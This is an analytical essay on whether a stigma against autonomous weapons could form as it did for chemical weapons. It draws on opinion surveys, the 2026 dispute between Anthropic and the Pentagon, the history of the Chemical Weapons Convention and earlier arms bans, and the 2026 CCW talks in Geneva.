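A survey by the political scientist Carpenter (2013) found that about 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Soldiers, veterans and their families were more opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most opposed. Officers' dislike of gas helped keep it out of use in the Second World War, so a similar dislike of autonomous weapons would help campaigners against them. But the survey took place nearly a decade before cheap self-guided drones appeared over Ukraine, and soldiers who have since depended on such drones may think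 differently.

In December 2018 Ipsos polled people in 26 countries about autonomous weapons for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch (2019), which coordinated the campaign, reported that 61% opposed their use and 22% supported it, which leaves about one person in six without a clear view. The question didn't specify a war or an alternative weapon, so someone who dislikes all weapons would have given the same answer as someone who dislikes only autonomy.

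Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, added the missing context in a 2016 experiment. He repeated a version of Carpenter's question and also gave people scenarios in which autonomous weapons had more military value than the alternatives. Opposition fell substantially in those scenarios. Carpenter objected that this was a poor way to measure the public conscience, and Horowitz defended the method in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016).

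A bare question captures people's first reaction, which a campaign can use in peacetime. A scenario comes closer to the choice a government would put to its citizens during a war. A taboo has to hold in wartime, and by that test much of the opposition Horowitz measured was not a taboo.

### Two drones and five stories

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka separated dislike of autonomy from dislike of war by asking people to choose between two drones. They told 999 Americans about a UN-mandated counterinsurgency operation in which a commander could send either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. Each person read one of five randomly assigned versions of the story, which differed in each drone's risk of hitting the wrong target and in whether they made clear that military officers would be held responsible for civilian deaths.

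Many people initially disliked the autonomous drone, but support shifted quickly and significantly towards it when they read that it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Making officers explicitly responsible had no detectable effect. This is surprising because 53% of opponents in a 2020 Ipsos survey had agreed that such weapons would be unaccountable. People may give accountability as a reason for their opposition even when it isn't the real cause.

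The researchers also went back to the same people and measured how sensitive they were to violations of dignity. They found only limited evidence that more sensitive people were more opposed to autonomous weapons.

About 200 people received each version of the story. With groups that small, the experiment could easily miss a real change of five or even ten percentage points, so responsibility may still matter a little. The evidence on dignity is weaker still, because it comes from comparing people who already differed rather than randomly assigned groups. But accuracy clearly mattered more than either responsibility or dignity.

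These results are awkward for Rosert and Sauer, since the objection they want to put first seems to move people least. They could fairly reply that a survey records what people think before a campaign has reached them. Hardly anyone in 1899 had feelings about gas shells, which did not yet exist. But that would mean campaigners have to build most of the stigma themselves.

### Nine countries in 2026

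The most thorough recent survey is more encouraging for them. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people, conducted in January in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. They asked about six military uses of AI, some lethal and some not, with software that only advised, needed a human in the loop, or acted alone.

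Support fell as the uses became more lethal and more automated. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries, including China and the United States, whose governments disagree on most issues in the Geneva talks. So respondents, who had probably never read a draft treaty, were most uneasy about roughly the uses that campaigners want to ban.

The rest of the survey offers less support for a ban. People who thought AI beneficial in general were the most likely to support its military use, followed by people with hawkish views on force. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions mainly affected views on fully autonomous killing and did not turn people against military AI as a whole. Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose its military use, but those people were more supportive. Perhaps some of them think AI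 is dangerous but that their country cannot do without it. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive.

Jungherr and colleagues describe the public as "conditionally permissive". They also cite a 2026 study by Horowitz and Maxey, which found that some opponents of autonomous weapons object out of moral conviction, while others would change their minds if the weapons worked well. A taboo might grow from the first group if it is large enough. None of the nine countries was Russia, Ukraine, Israel or Türkiye, where people have more direct experience of these weapons or of the companies that make them.

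### The same tests on gas

*Too Brutal for War* reports a study of chemical weapons that used similar methods. In this conjoint experiment, Americans judged imaginary military strikes. The weapon, the expected deaths and the chance of success varied randomly and separately, so the experiment could measure how much the kind of weapon mattered when everything else was equal.

*Too Brutal for War* reports that people choosing between strikes cared most about expected casualties and also considered effectiveness, but had strong preferences about the weapon itself. They preferred cyber attacks, followed in order by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. They often chose a strike with a more accepted weapon over one that would have worked better or killed fewer people.

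In an earlier experiment, Americans disapproved more of a chemical attack on a terrorist camp than of a strike on it with a small nuclear weapon. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2023), in *The lesser evil?*, followed this up with a study of 2,350 Americans and Britons and found that people's views of the two kinds of strike did not depend only on their knowledge of which does more harm. The two studies differ on whether gas or nuclear weapons repel people more, probably because the scenarios differ. Both found that calling a weapon chemical reduces support for it for reasons beyond its effects.

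Autonomous weapons seem to repel people less than gas does on the nearest equivalent test, where a slight advantage in accuracy won many people over. The comparison is rough because people in the drone experiment chose between two nearly identical aircraft, while those who judged gas compared it with quite different weapons. Adding an autonomous drone to the list in a conjoint experiment would be a much better test, since people would judge it alongside gas and cluster munitions.

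A taboo should also make people reluctant to admit that they disagree with it. Researchers can measure this with a list experiment, which asks people how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Half the people get one extra, sensitive statement. If the average is 2.1 without it and 2.4 with it, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement. Three list experiments found that 10% to 17% of Americans misreport their views on using chemical weapons when asked directly.

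Sincere opposition to gas is therefore somewhat weaker than ordinary polls suggest. Some people who would accept gas feel enough social pressure to hide it, as they would under a taboo. If the same test found that nobody hides support for autonomous weapons, that would be strong evidence that no taboo against them exists yet, even if a majority says it opposes them.

### Voters and governments

None of these surveys shows what a government would do. The respondents do not command armies, and Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf's *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* found substantial differences between elites and the public. But experiments with politicians and officers suggest that public opinion affects their judgement about using force. That influence is probably weaker where a government can jail its critics, as in Russia and China.

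American public support for using gas seems to have grown in the last year of the war against Japan, but the government still did not use it, for reasons that had little to do with polls.

By contrast, most Americans in Carpenter's survey opposed autonomous weapons, but the US government opposes a binding treaty on them. Polls are best read as a rough guide to the political damage a government would suffer for using a weapon openly. For autonomous weapons that damage currently looks modest, especially if a government can say that the weapons make fewer mistakes.

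### Chemists in 1915 and AI researchers in 2015

Designers could make a weapon harder to obtain by refusing to work on it. In 2015 more than 3,000 researchers in AI and robotics signed an open letter warning of a "military AI arms race" (Sauer 2016, *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*). They compared themselves with chemists and biologists, most of whom, they wrote, have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons.

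That describes chemists today, but it would have been a poor description in 1915. Fritz Haber proposed the chlorine cylinders, and he later received the 1918 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for making ammonia. British chemists had already offered their own army an irritant, and after the war American chemists lobbied against the Geneva Protocol. A few chemists protested, including Hermann Staudinger, a German working in Zurich. He criticised gas warfare publicly, and Haber accused him of harming his country.

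Most chemists turned against chemical weapons long after governments had condemned them, and by the end of the twentieth century the chemical industry was helping to negotiate the CWC. Refusal by scientists therefore looks more like a result of the stigma on gas than a cause of it. The AI researchers spoke up much earlier than the chemists did, before armies had used autonomous weapons widely. But signing a letter required little sacrifice and did not commit any of them to turning down a contract.

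### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A refusal in 2026 was far more expensive. In July 2025 the Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototypes of military AI tools. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed in these documents to build tools that would "improve military advantage", so none of the four, including Anthropic, was refusing to help an army fight.

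The Pentagon insisted that AI companies permit "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and defended them on different grounds. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, called mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values. It said fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them and the necessary safeguards did not exist. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable.

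Amodei's objection is contingent, the kind that Rosert and Sauer warn campaigners against. Nothing in his statement would stop Anthropic from supplying a fully autonomous weapon once the software was reliable and the safeguards were in place, whereas a chemist who refuses to make sarin would still refuse if the weapon became more accurate.

In response, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and forbade defence contractors to do any business with it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers within weeks (Vincent, *DOD poised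 to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal, partly because Hegseth acted under two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained AI model might shut down during a military operation.

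Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not ruled by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

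### The companies that signed

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February, two days after Amodei's statement. OpenAI lists directing autonomous weapons among its "red lines", but it lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. The contract wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, so the clause adds little to the limits the Pentagon already sets for itself. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules in force when it was signed, so the clause does protect against a later loosening of policy.

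OpenAI also relies on a technical barrier, running its models in the cloud rather than installing them on military devices. A small drone under heavy jamming cannot reach a distant data centre, so this rules out the use that matters most in Ukraine. The barrier would be weaker for a ship or a command post with a dependable connection, though OpenAI says its safeguards and staff would prevent such use there as well.

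In April, Google agreed to the use of its AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to a Fudan University summary of press reports. Its contract adds that the AI should not be used in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision and control. On 1 May the Pentagon announced similar deals with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI, bringing the total to seven with OpenAI, Google and xAI. The Miami Herald reported that the companies had agreed to "any lawful use". One company said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*.

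Anthropic's refusal therefore kept its own models out of such weapons but did not leave the Pentagon short of AI. Refusals can deny an army a weapon only if nearly everyone with the skill to make it refuses, and the skill needed here is common. The cheap guidance modules on Ukrainian drones run far smaller programs than Claude, so even a joint refusal by the largest AI companies would hardly affect them. Chlorine presented the same problem in 1915, because any industrial country could make it.

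The dispute is better evidence about stigma than about supply. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, their employers' competitor, and so did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reported that tech workers urged Amazon and Microsoft to follow Anthropic's example. Even companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms wanted the public to know that their contracts mentioned human control. They seem to feel something like the embarrassment of refusing to condemn gas in 1899.

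Drone makers are much less embarrassed about autonomy than chemical companies are about poison. The maker of the Kargu-2 advertised the drone's autonomy, but no chemical company could market nerve gas to an army that way.

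## How the chemical treaty was won and where the autonomous weapons talks stand

By 1925 disgust at gas was strong enough to produce a ban on using it, but governments took another 68 years to sign a ban on having it. The main change in that time was in the policies of the two countries with the largest stocks, the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia now lead the opposition to a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, so it matters how they came to accept a ban on having chemical weapons.

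### From banning use to banning possession

In the late 1960s diplomats at the UN's disarmament committee in Geneva discussed chemical and germ weapons together. Britain proposed in 1968 that they deal with germ weapons first, and the United States gave up its germ weapons the next year. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and obliged its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. Those negotiations moved slowly because armies still kept gas for retaliation and neither superpower would destroy its stock without a way to verify that the other had done the same. The United States and the Soviet Union held private talks from 1977 to 1980 but could not agree on how to check each other's compliance.

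In 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush brought an American draft treaty to Geneva. It would have let inspectors into suspected sites at 24 hours' notice, with no right of refusal. Some American officials seem to have counted on Moscow to reject it. Moscow did object, partly because the draft covered government-owned sites, which in the Soviet Union meant all of industry, but left out most private American plants. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev's government announced that it had stopped making chemical weapons, showed foreign diplomats its munitions at the Shikhany test site and accepted inspections without a right of refusal.

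The Pentagon now had to consider what foreign inspectors might see at American bases that had nothing to do with gas. In 1991 the United States backed away from its own proposal and, with Britain, Australia and Japan, suggested giving the host country more time and more control. Britain had already run trial inspections at its own military sites and found that a host could cover secret equipment and still convince inspectors that it held no gas. Governments also disagreed over who should authorise a challenge inspection. China and several developing countries wanted the treaty's Executive Council to approve each one in advance, while most Western governments wanted no vote at all. They compromised by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the Council voted to stop it.

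Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s made the talks more urgent and embarrassed the chemical industry, because Western companies had sold Iraq ingredients and equipment. Exporting countries began coordinating their controls in 1985. In 1989 it emerged that a West German firm, Imhausen-Chemie, had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. That September, industry representatives met officials from more than 60 governments in Canberra and backed a complete ban. Companies wanted to end their association with chemical weapons, and taking part gave them a chance to shape the rules for inspecting their own plants. In 1997 the American industry had a further reason to lobby the Senate for ratification, because the CWC restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. The industry's trade association estimated that staying out could cost up to $600 million a year in exports.

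In June 1990 Bush, by then president, and Gorbachev agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each by the end of 2002. The accord never took effect, because the two sides could not finish the inspection rules and Russia lacked money for destruction, but it showed other governments that the largest holders were prepared to disarm. Bush still wanted to keep about 2% of the American stock until every country capable of making gas had joined the treaty, and the right to retaliate in kind. Developing countries objected that this would divide members into those with gas and those without, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does with nuclear weapons.

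Bush dropped both demands in May 1991, a few months after American forces had defeated a gas-armed Iraq without needing gas themselves. Congress had ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of its ageing chemical stock, and that work had already begun when Bush made his decision.

| Year | Step | Who took it | One of the two largest holders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Accepting inspections without refusal | Soviet Union | Yes |
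| 1989 | Backing a complete ban in Canberra | Chemical industry | No |
| 1990 | Agreeing to destroy most stocks | United States and Soviet Union | Yes |
| 1991 | Giving up retaliation in kind and a reserve stock | United States | Yes |
| 1991–1992 | Settling for inspections that the host can manage | Most negotiating states, after an American retreat | Partly |

The Geneva conference that finished the text of the CWC in September 1992 worked by consensus, as the CCW does, but this did not prevent a treaty once the superpowers wanted one. The US Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before it came into force, and Russia joined that November.

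The order of events favours the utility view, because governments made the decisive concessions after concluding that they could do without gas. But armies keep plenty of weapons they hardly need, and having little use for gas would not by itself have made them accept foreign inspectors. Iraq's victims and the embarrassed companies gave governments a reason to complete the treaty.

### Bullets, balloons and lasers

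No leading military power has yet concluded that it can do without autonomous weapons. Campaigners therefore also look to ex ante regulation, an approach with few precedents in which governments make rules before a weapon comes into wide use.

The oldest is the ban on exploding bullets. Engineers first designed these to blow up ammunition wagons, but by 1867 they had versions that exploded in soft targets, including people. Russia, which had the bullets, offered to give them up if others did, and 19 states signed a declaration in St Petersburg in 1868. Britain, which relied on technology to make up for a small army, secured a clause limiting the ban to wars among the signatories, which left it free to use the bullets in its colonies.

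British forces later adopted the dum-dum, a bullet that spread open inside the body instead of exploding. The government told Parliament that the dum-dum did not break the 1868 declaration, but it struggled to argue that the bullet respected the declaration's purpose. At The Hague in 1899 the British delegate Sir John Ardagh defended it as necessary against "savage" enemies who kept charging after several wounds. The other powers banned it anyway, partly because they expected the ban to hurt Britain most. By 1907 Britain had accepted the rule to protect its reputation, although some officers still wanted the bullet. The 1868 declaration, though narrow and with a colonial loophole, had thus helped to produce a broader rule.

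The rule on bombing from the air did much worse. By the time the 1899 balloon ban came up for renewal in 1907, several major powers were making progress with aircraft and had turned against the ban. Britain had stayed out of the first ban but supported the renewal, because it now feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. So states that expect a weapon to be useful can support a ban or oppose it, depending on who they expect to benefit.

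The delegates of 1907 added the words "by whatever means" to the rule against bombarding undefended towns, which extended it to aircraft. Jurists drafted fuller rules on air warfare in 1923, but no government adopted them. The League of Nations still cited the draft when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities in the 1930s, and a Tokyo court cited it in 1963 when it considered the atomic bombings. In 1977 governments agreed on treaty rules for air attacks on land targets.

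This is the main argument for writing rules early even if they fail, because later lawmakers can build on the wording and the embarrassment that a failed rule leaves behind. The rules on gas followed the same pattern from 1899 to 1925 and then to 1993. But the argument is hard to test, since people forget failed rules that didn't influence later ones, and governments might have agreed to the 1977 rules after the Second World War without any earlier drafts. During the delay between the first ban on bombing and the 1977 treaty, air raids killed enormous numbers of civilians.

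Blinding lasers are the best example of an early ban that worked. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed that governments condemn laser weapons intended to blind soldiers. Most governments paid little attention because no army had used one, and many officials thought the subject was science fiction. Campaigners had no victims to show, so in 1994 the ICRC published a pamphlet whose title paired gas in 1918 with lasers in the 1990s, recalling the soldiers blinded by mustard gas. Early in 1995 manufacturers advertised two laser weapons that could blind people, which made the danger harder to dismiss. The Pentagon had opposed a ban but reversed its position that year and cancelled its research. In October the members of the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently.

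The law professor Rebecca Crootof argued in a 2015 essay for Lawfare that the ban on blinding lasers is a poor precedent for autonomous weapons. Doctors cannot repair the damage a blinding laser does, while a self-guided drone causes ordinary wounds. Armies had not come to depend on blinding lasers and had other ways to do the same job. The ban was also narrow and let armies keep lasers for aiming and measuring distance, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons would cover a broad category that includes weapons already in service, such as ships' anti-missile guns.

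Crootof's reasons are strong arguments against a total ban, but weaker ones against the ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people. That proposal would not cover missile defences and is more like the laser ban. Still, an army facing infantry under heavy jamming might badly want the weapons it would ban.

### Thirteen years in Geneva

In November 2013 the members of the CCW decided to start discussing autonomous weapons. Their expert group (GGE) first met in 2017, after three years of informal meetings. In 2019 it produced eleven guiding principles, including that the law of war applies to these weapons. Early in the talks the United States wanted governments to improve their understanding instead of "trying to decide possible outcomes", according to a statement by the American ambassador in Geneva, collected with Wood's *Remarks at UNGA Thematic Discussion on Other Weapons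 of Mass Destruction*. By late 2021 it wanted a non-binding code of conduct, Truthout's *Biden Administration Rejects Calls for Ban on Killer Robots* reported.

The group made little progress until the end of 2023, when the members gave it a more concrete task. The experts were to write, by consensus, the elements of an instrument, without prejudging whether the instrument would be legally binding. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) traces this mandate to the decision that founded the group. The experts had 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The members' own annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament monitoring project.

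By contrast, the UN General Assembly in New York, which votes by majority, passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with Russia and India among those against. A year later, 166 states voted for a second resolution and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. In November 2025, 156 states backed another resolution in committee, but the United States voted against it after supporting the previous two. The resolutions are not legally binding. The latest called on the CCW's members to finish their text "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

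Support for negotiating grew in Geneva too. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft. By August 2026 more than 70 had said so, including 66 CCW members, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Those 66 are just over half of the CCW's 128 members, a share that would win a vote in New York but counts for little under a consensus rule.

The group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, nearly failed. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reports that the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions to a draft that most of the others supported. A senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over the previous six months, and the United States formally approached at least six countries for support. The group adopted its text by consensus, but the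 final version dropped earlier requirements that the weapons be reliable and predictable and that armies be able to trace what the weapons had done. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Norway publicly regretted the loss.

### Why governments want a treaty or refuse one

A week later, at a meeting to prepare for the November review conference, the delegations explained their reasons, which the United Nations transcript records in unusual detail.

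Russia argued that the law of war already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that nobody had given a convincing reason for preventive restrictions. It also claimed that such weapons could greatly reduce the harm the law of war exists to prevent. It wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion.

The United States accepted that much work remained but, unlike the treaty's supporters, saw this as a reason to continue the talks. Its delegate said the group had simply needed more time on questions such as when an army must repeat its legal review of a modified weapon, and suggested a multi-year mandate, smaller groups of specialists, and voluntary exchanges between armies about their practice. By the eve of the conference, the United States was proposing five more years of talks leading to a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks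 on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

India wanted a mandate long enough for the group to go on deliberating, and it warned that "stigmatization of emerging technologies should be avoided". This warning bears directly on Price's account of gas, which gives a government good reason to stop a stigma before it forms. Türkiye went further than most, saying in another United Nations transcript that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. China kept its options open and supported developing rules through a mandate acceptable to everyone.

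Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the case for a binding treaty. Austria argued that without common rules, each government would interpret the law in its own way, which would weaken the law. Mexico reasoned that the expert group's unresolved disputes showed which questions a negotiation should settle. Brazil rejected any extension of the existing discussions. Panama proposed that if governments insisted on more talks, they should at least cut them to five days a year. The ICRC's representative said that the group had finished its work.

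Several governments took positions between the two camps. Norway wanted to negotiate on the existing text and thought the result could combine binding rules with guidelines. Britain, Germany and France were willing to negotiate a text while leaving its legal force open. Singapore said it hoped for binding rules eventually, but it also said a treaty could hardly work without the states most able to build the weapons.

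The chemical record partly supports Singapore's position, since much of the CWC's success came from the Americans and Russians destroying their stocks under it. But the 1925 Protocol lasted half a century without American ratification, and the United States still refrained from using gas in the Second World War. A rule can influence a major power that has not joined if it has other reasons for restraint.

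The history of gas weakens the argument that existing law is enough. A general ban on poison already existed in 1899, but only the specific ban on gas shells let people condemn gas by name. The United States could fairly answer that a specific rule helps only if it is clear, and that the GGE text mostly restates general law. But that is an objection to this text, not to having a specific rule, and American and Russian changes helped make the text so general.

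### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The review conference opened on 16 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its procedural objections forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings. A senior Western diplomat had told Reuters that Russia also planned to stop the European Union, an observer, from speaking.

The chair of the talks proposed that members spend two years negotiating a legally binding protocol. Supporters of binding rules had a large majority, though counts vary. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives the campaigners' figure of 130 states, which must include countries outside the CCW because the treaty has only 128 members. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that 98 states at the conference supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

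*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording then shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and much of the account comes from unnamed delegates. The main versions were as follows.

| When | What the conference would ask the group to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
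| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain |
| Friday night | Work on "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By two in the morning, the treaty's supporters had dropped their demand for a binding result, but Russia still refused the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference ended after four o'clock.

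The group will now meet in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether its text should become a binding protocol. Any member can block that step. A diplomat from a country that favours new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to Reuters. Switzerland, which presided, called it a mandate to start drafting, in a ministry statement reprinted in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, acknowledged that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement in 2026, but the expert group's chair had already called that deadline unrealistic in March (Al-Monitor, 2026).

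The group's new task is a small advance, since it previously wrote elements for an instrument and must now write the instrument itself. The chemical talks also spent years under a similar mandate. In 1984 the Geneva conference let its chemical weapons committee work out a whole convention except for the final drafting, and the members finished the treaty eight years later. The weak mandate did little harm because the Soviet Union and the United States changed their policies while it was in force. If neither Russia nor the United States changes its policy by 2028, the group will probably produce guidelines or another compromise on wording.

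### Landmines, cluster munitions and the states that left

Supporters of a treaty can also negotiate outside the CCW, as they have done twice before after a CCW conference disappointed them. The first time followed a 1996 conference at which members agreed only to tighten the rules on anti-personnel landmines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every willing government to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban. At the negotiations in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could overrule objectors. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for its minefields in Korea, and stayed out when it did not get them. In December 1997, 122 states signed the ban.

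After the CCW's members failed to agree on negotiations in November 2006, Norway began a similar process on cluster munitions, which are bombs or shells that scatter many small explosives. Some of these explosives fail to go off and kill civilians years later. The treaty was ready for signature 25 months after the CCW's members failed to agree. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

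Both treaties achieved a good deal without those powers. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and legal trade in them has nearly stopped. The United States did not join, but it stopped producing anti-personnel mines in 1997 and hardly used them for decades, which shows some of the influence on outsiders that Price describes. That influence had limits, since the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, when it thought Ukraine needed them badly enough.

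Then Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that year that they would leave the landmine treaty, and all were out by the end of February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the landmine treaty, although under its terms a member at war cannot withdraw until the war is over. The loss is small in number, since about 160 states remain. But the five that left had the strongest military reason to use mines, because they all border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines across Ukraine on a huge scale.

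A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would have this weakness from the start. None of the seven states that led the call for binding rules borders Russia or expects to face massed infantry soon, so they would give up little under a ban. Frontline states might stay out, and any that joined could leave once they felt threatened. The CWC served its members better in this respect because it also bound Russia. Russia appears to have broken it in Ukraine, but Ukraine could still call on inspectors and appeal to a rule that Moscow claims to accept.

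South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September that moving them to separate forums would deepen the divisions. Russia, which would lose its veto in other forums, called them counterproductive. A treaty among willing states could include provisions that the GGE text lost, such as the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people. It could also give campaigners a clear rule to cite against governments that refuse it. If a process began in early 2027 and moved as fast as the landmine and cluster munition processes did, it could finish before the CCW group reports at the end of 2028.

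Supporters' strongest argument for moving quickly is that armies are buying autonomous weapons now, and the weapons will be harder to ban once armies depend on them. The strongest argument for waiting is that a treaty without any army that wants the weapons would restrain only armies that were not going to use them. The landmine treaty suggests that the choice may look different from one decade to the next. Finland joined it in 2012, when its border was quiet, and had left by January 2026.
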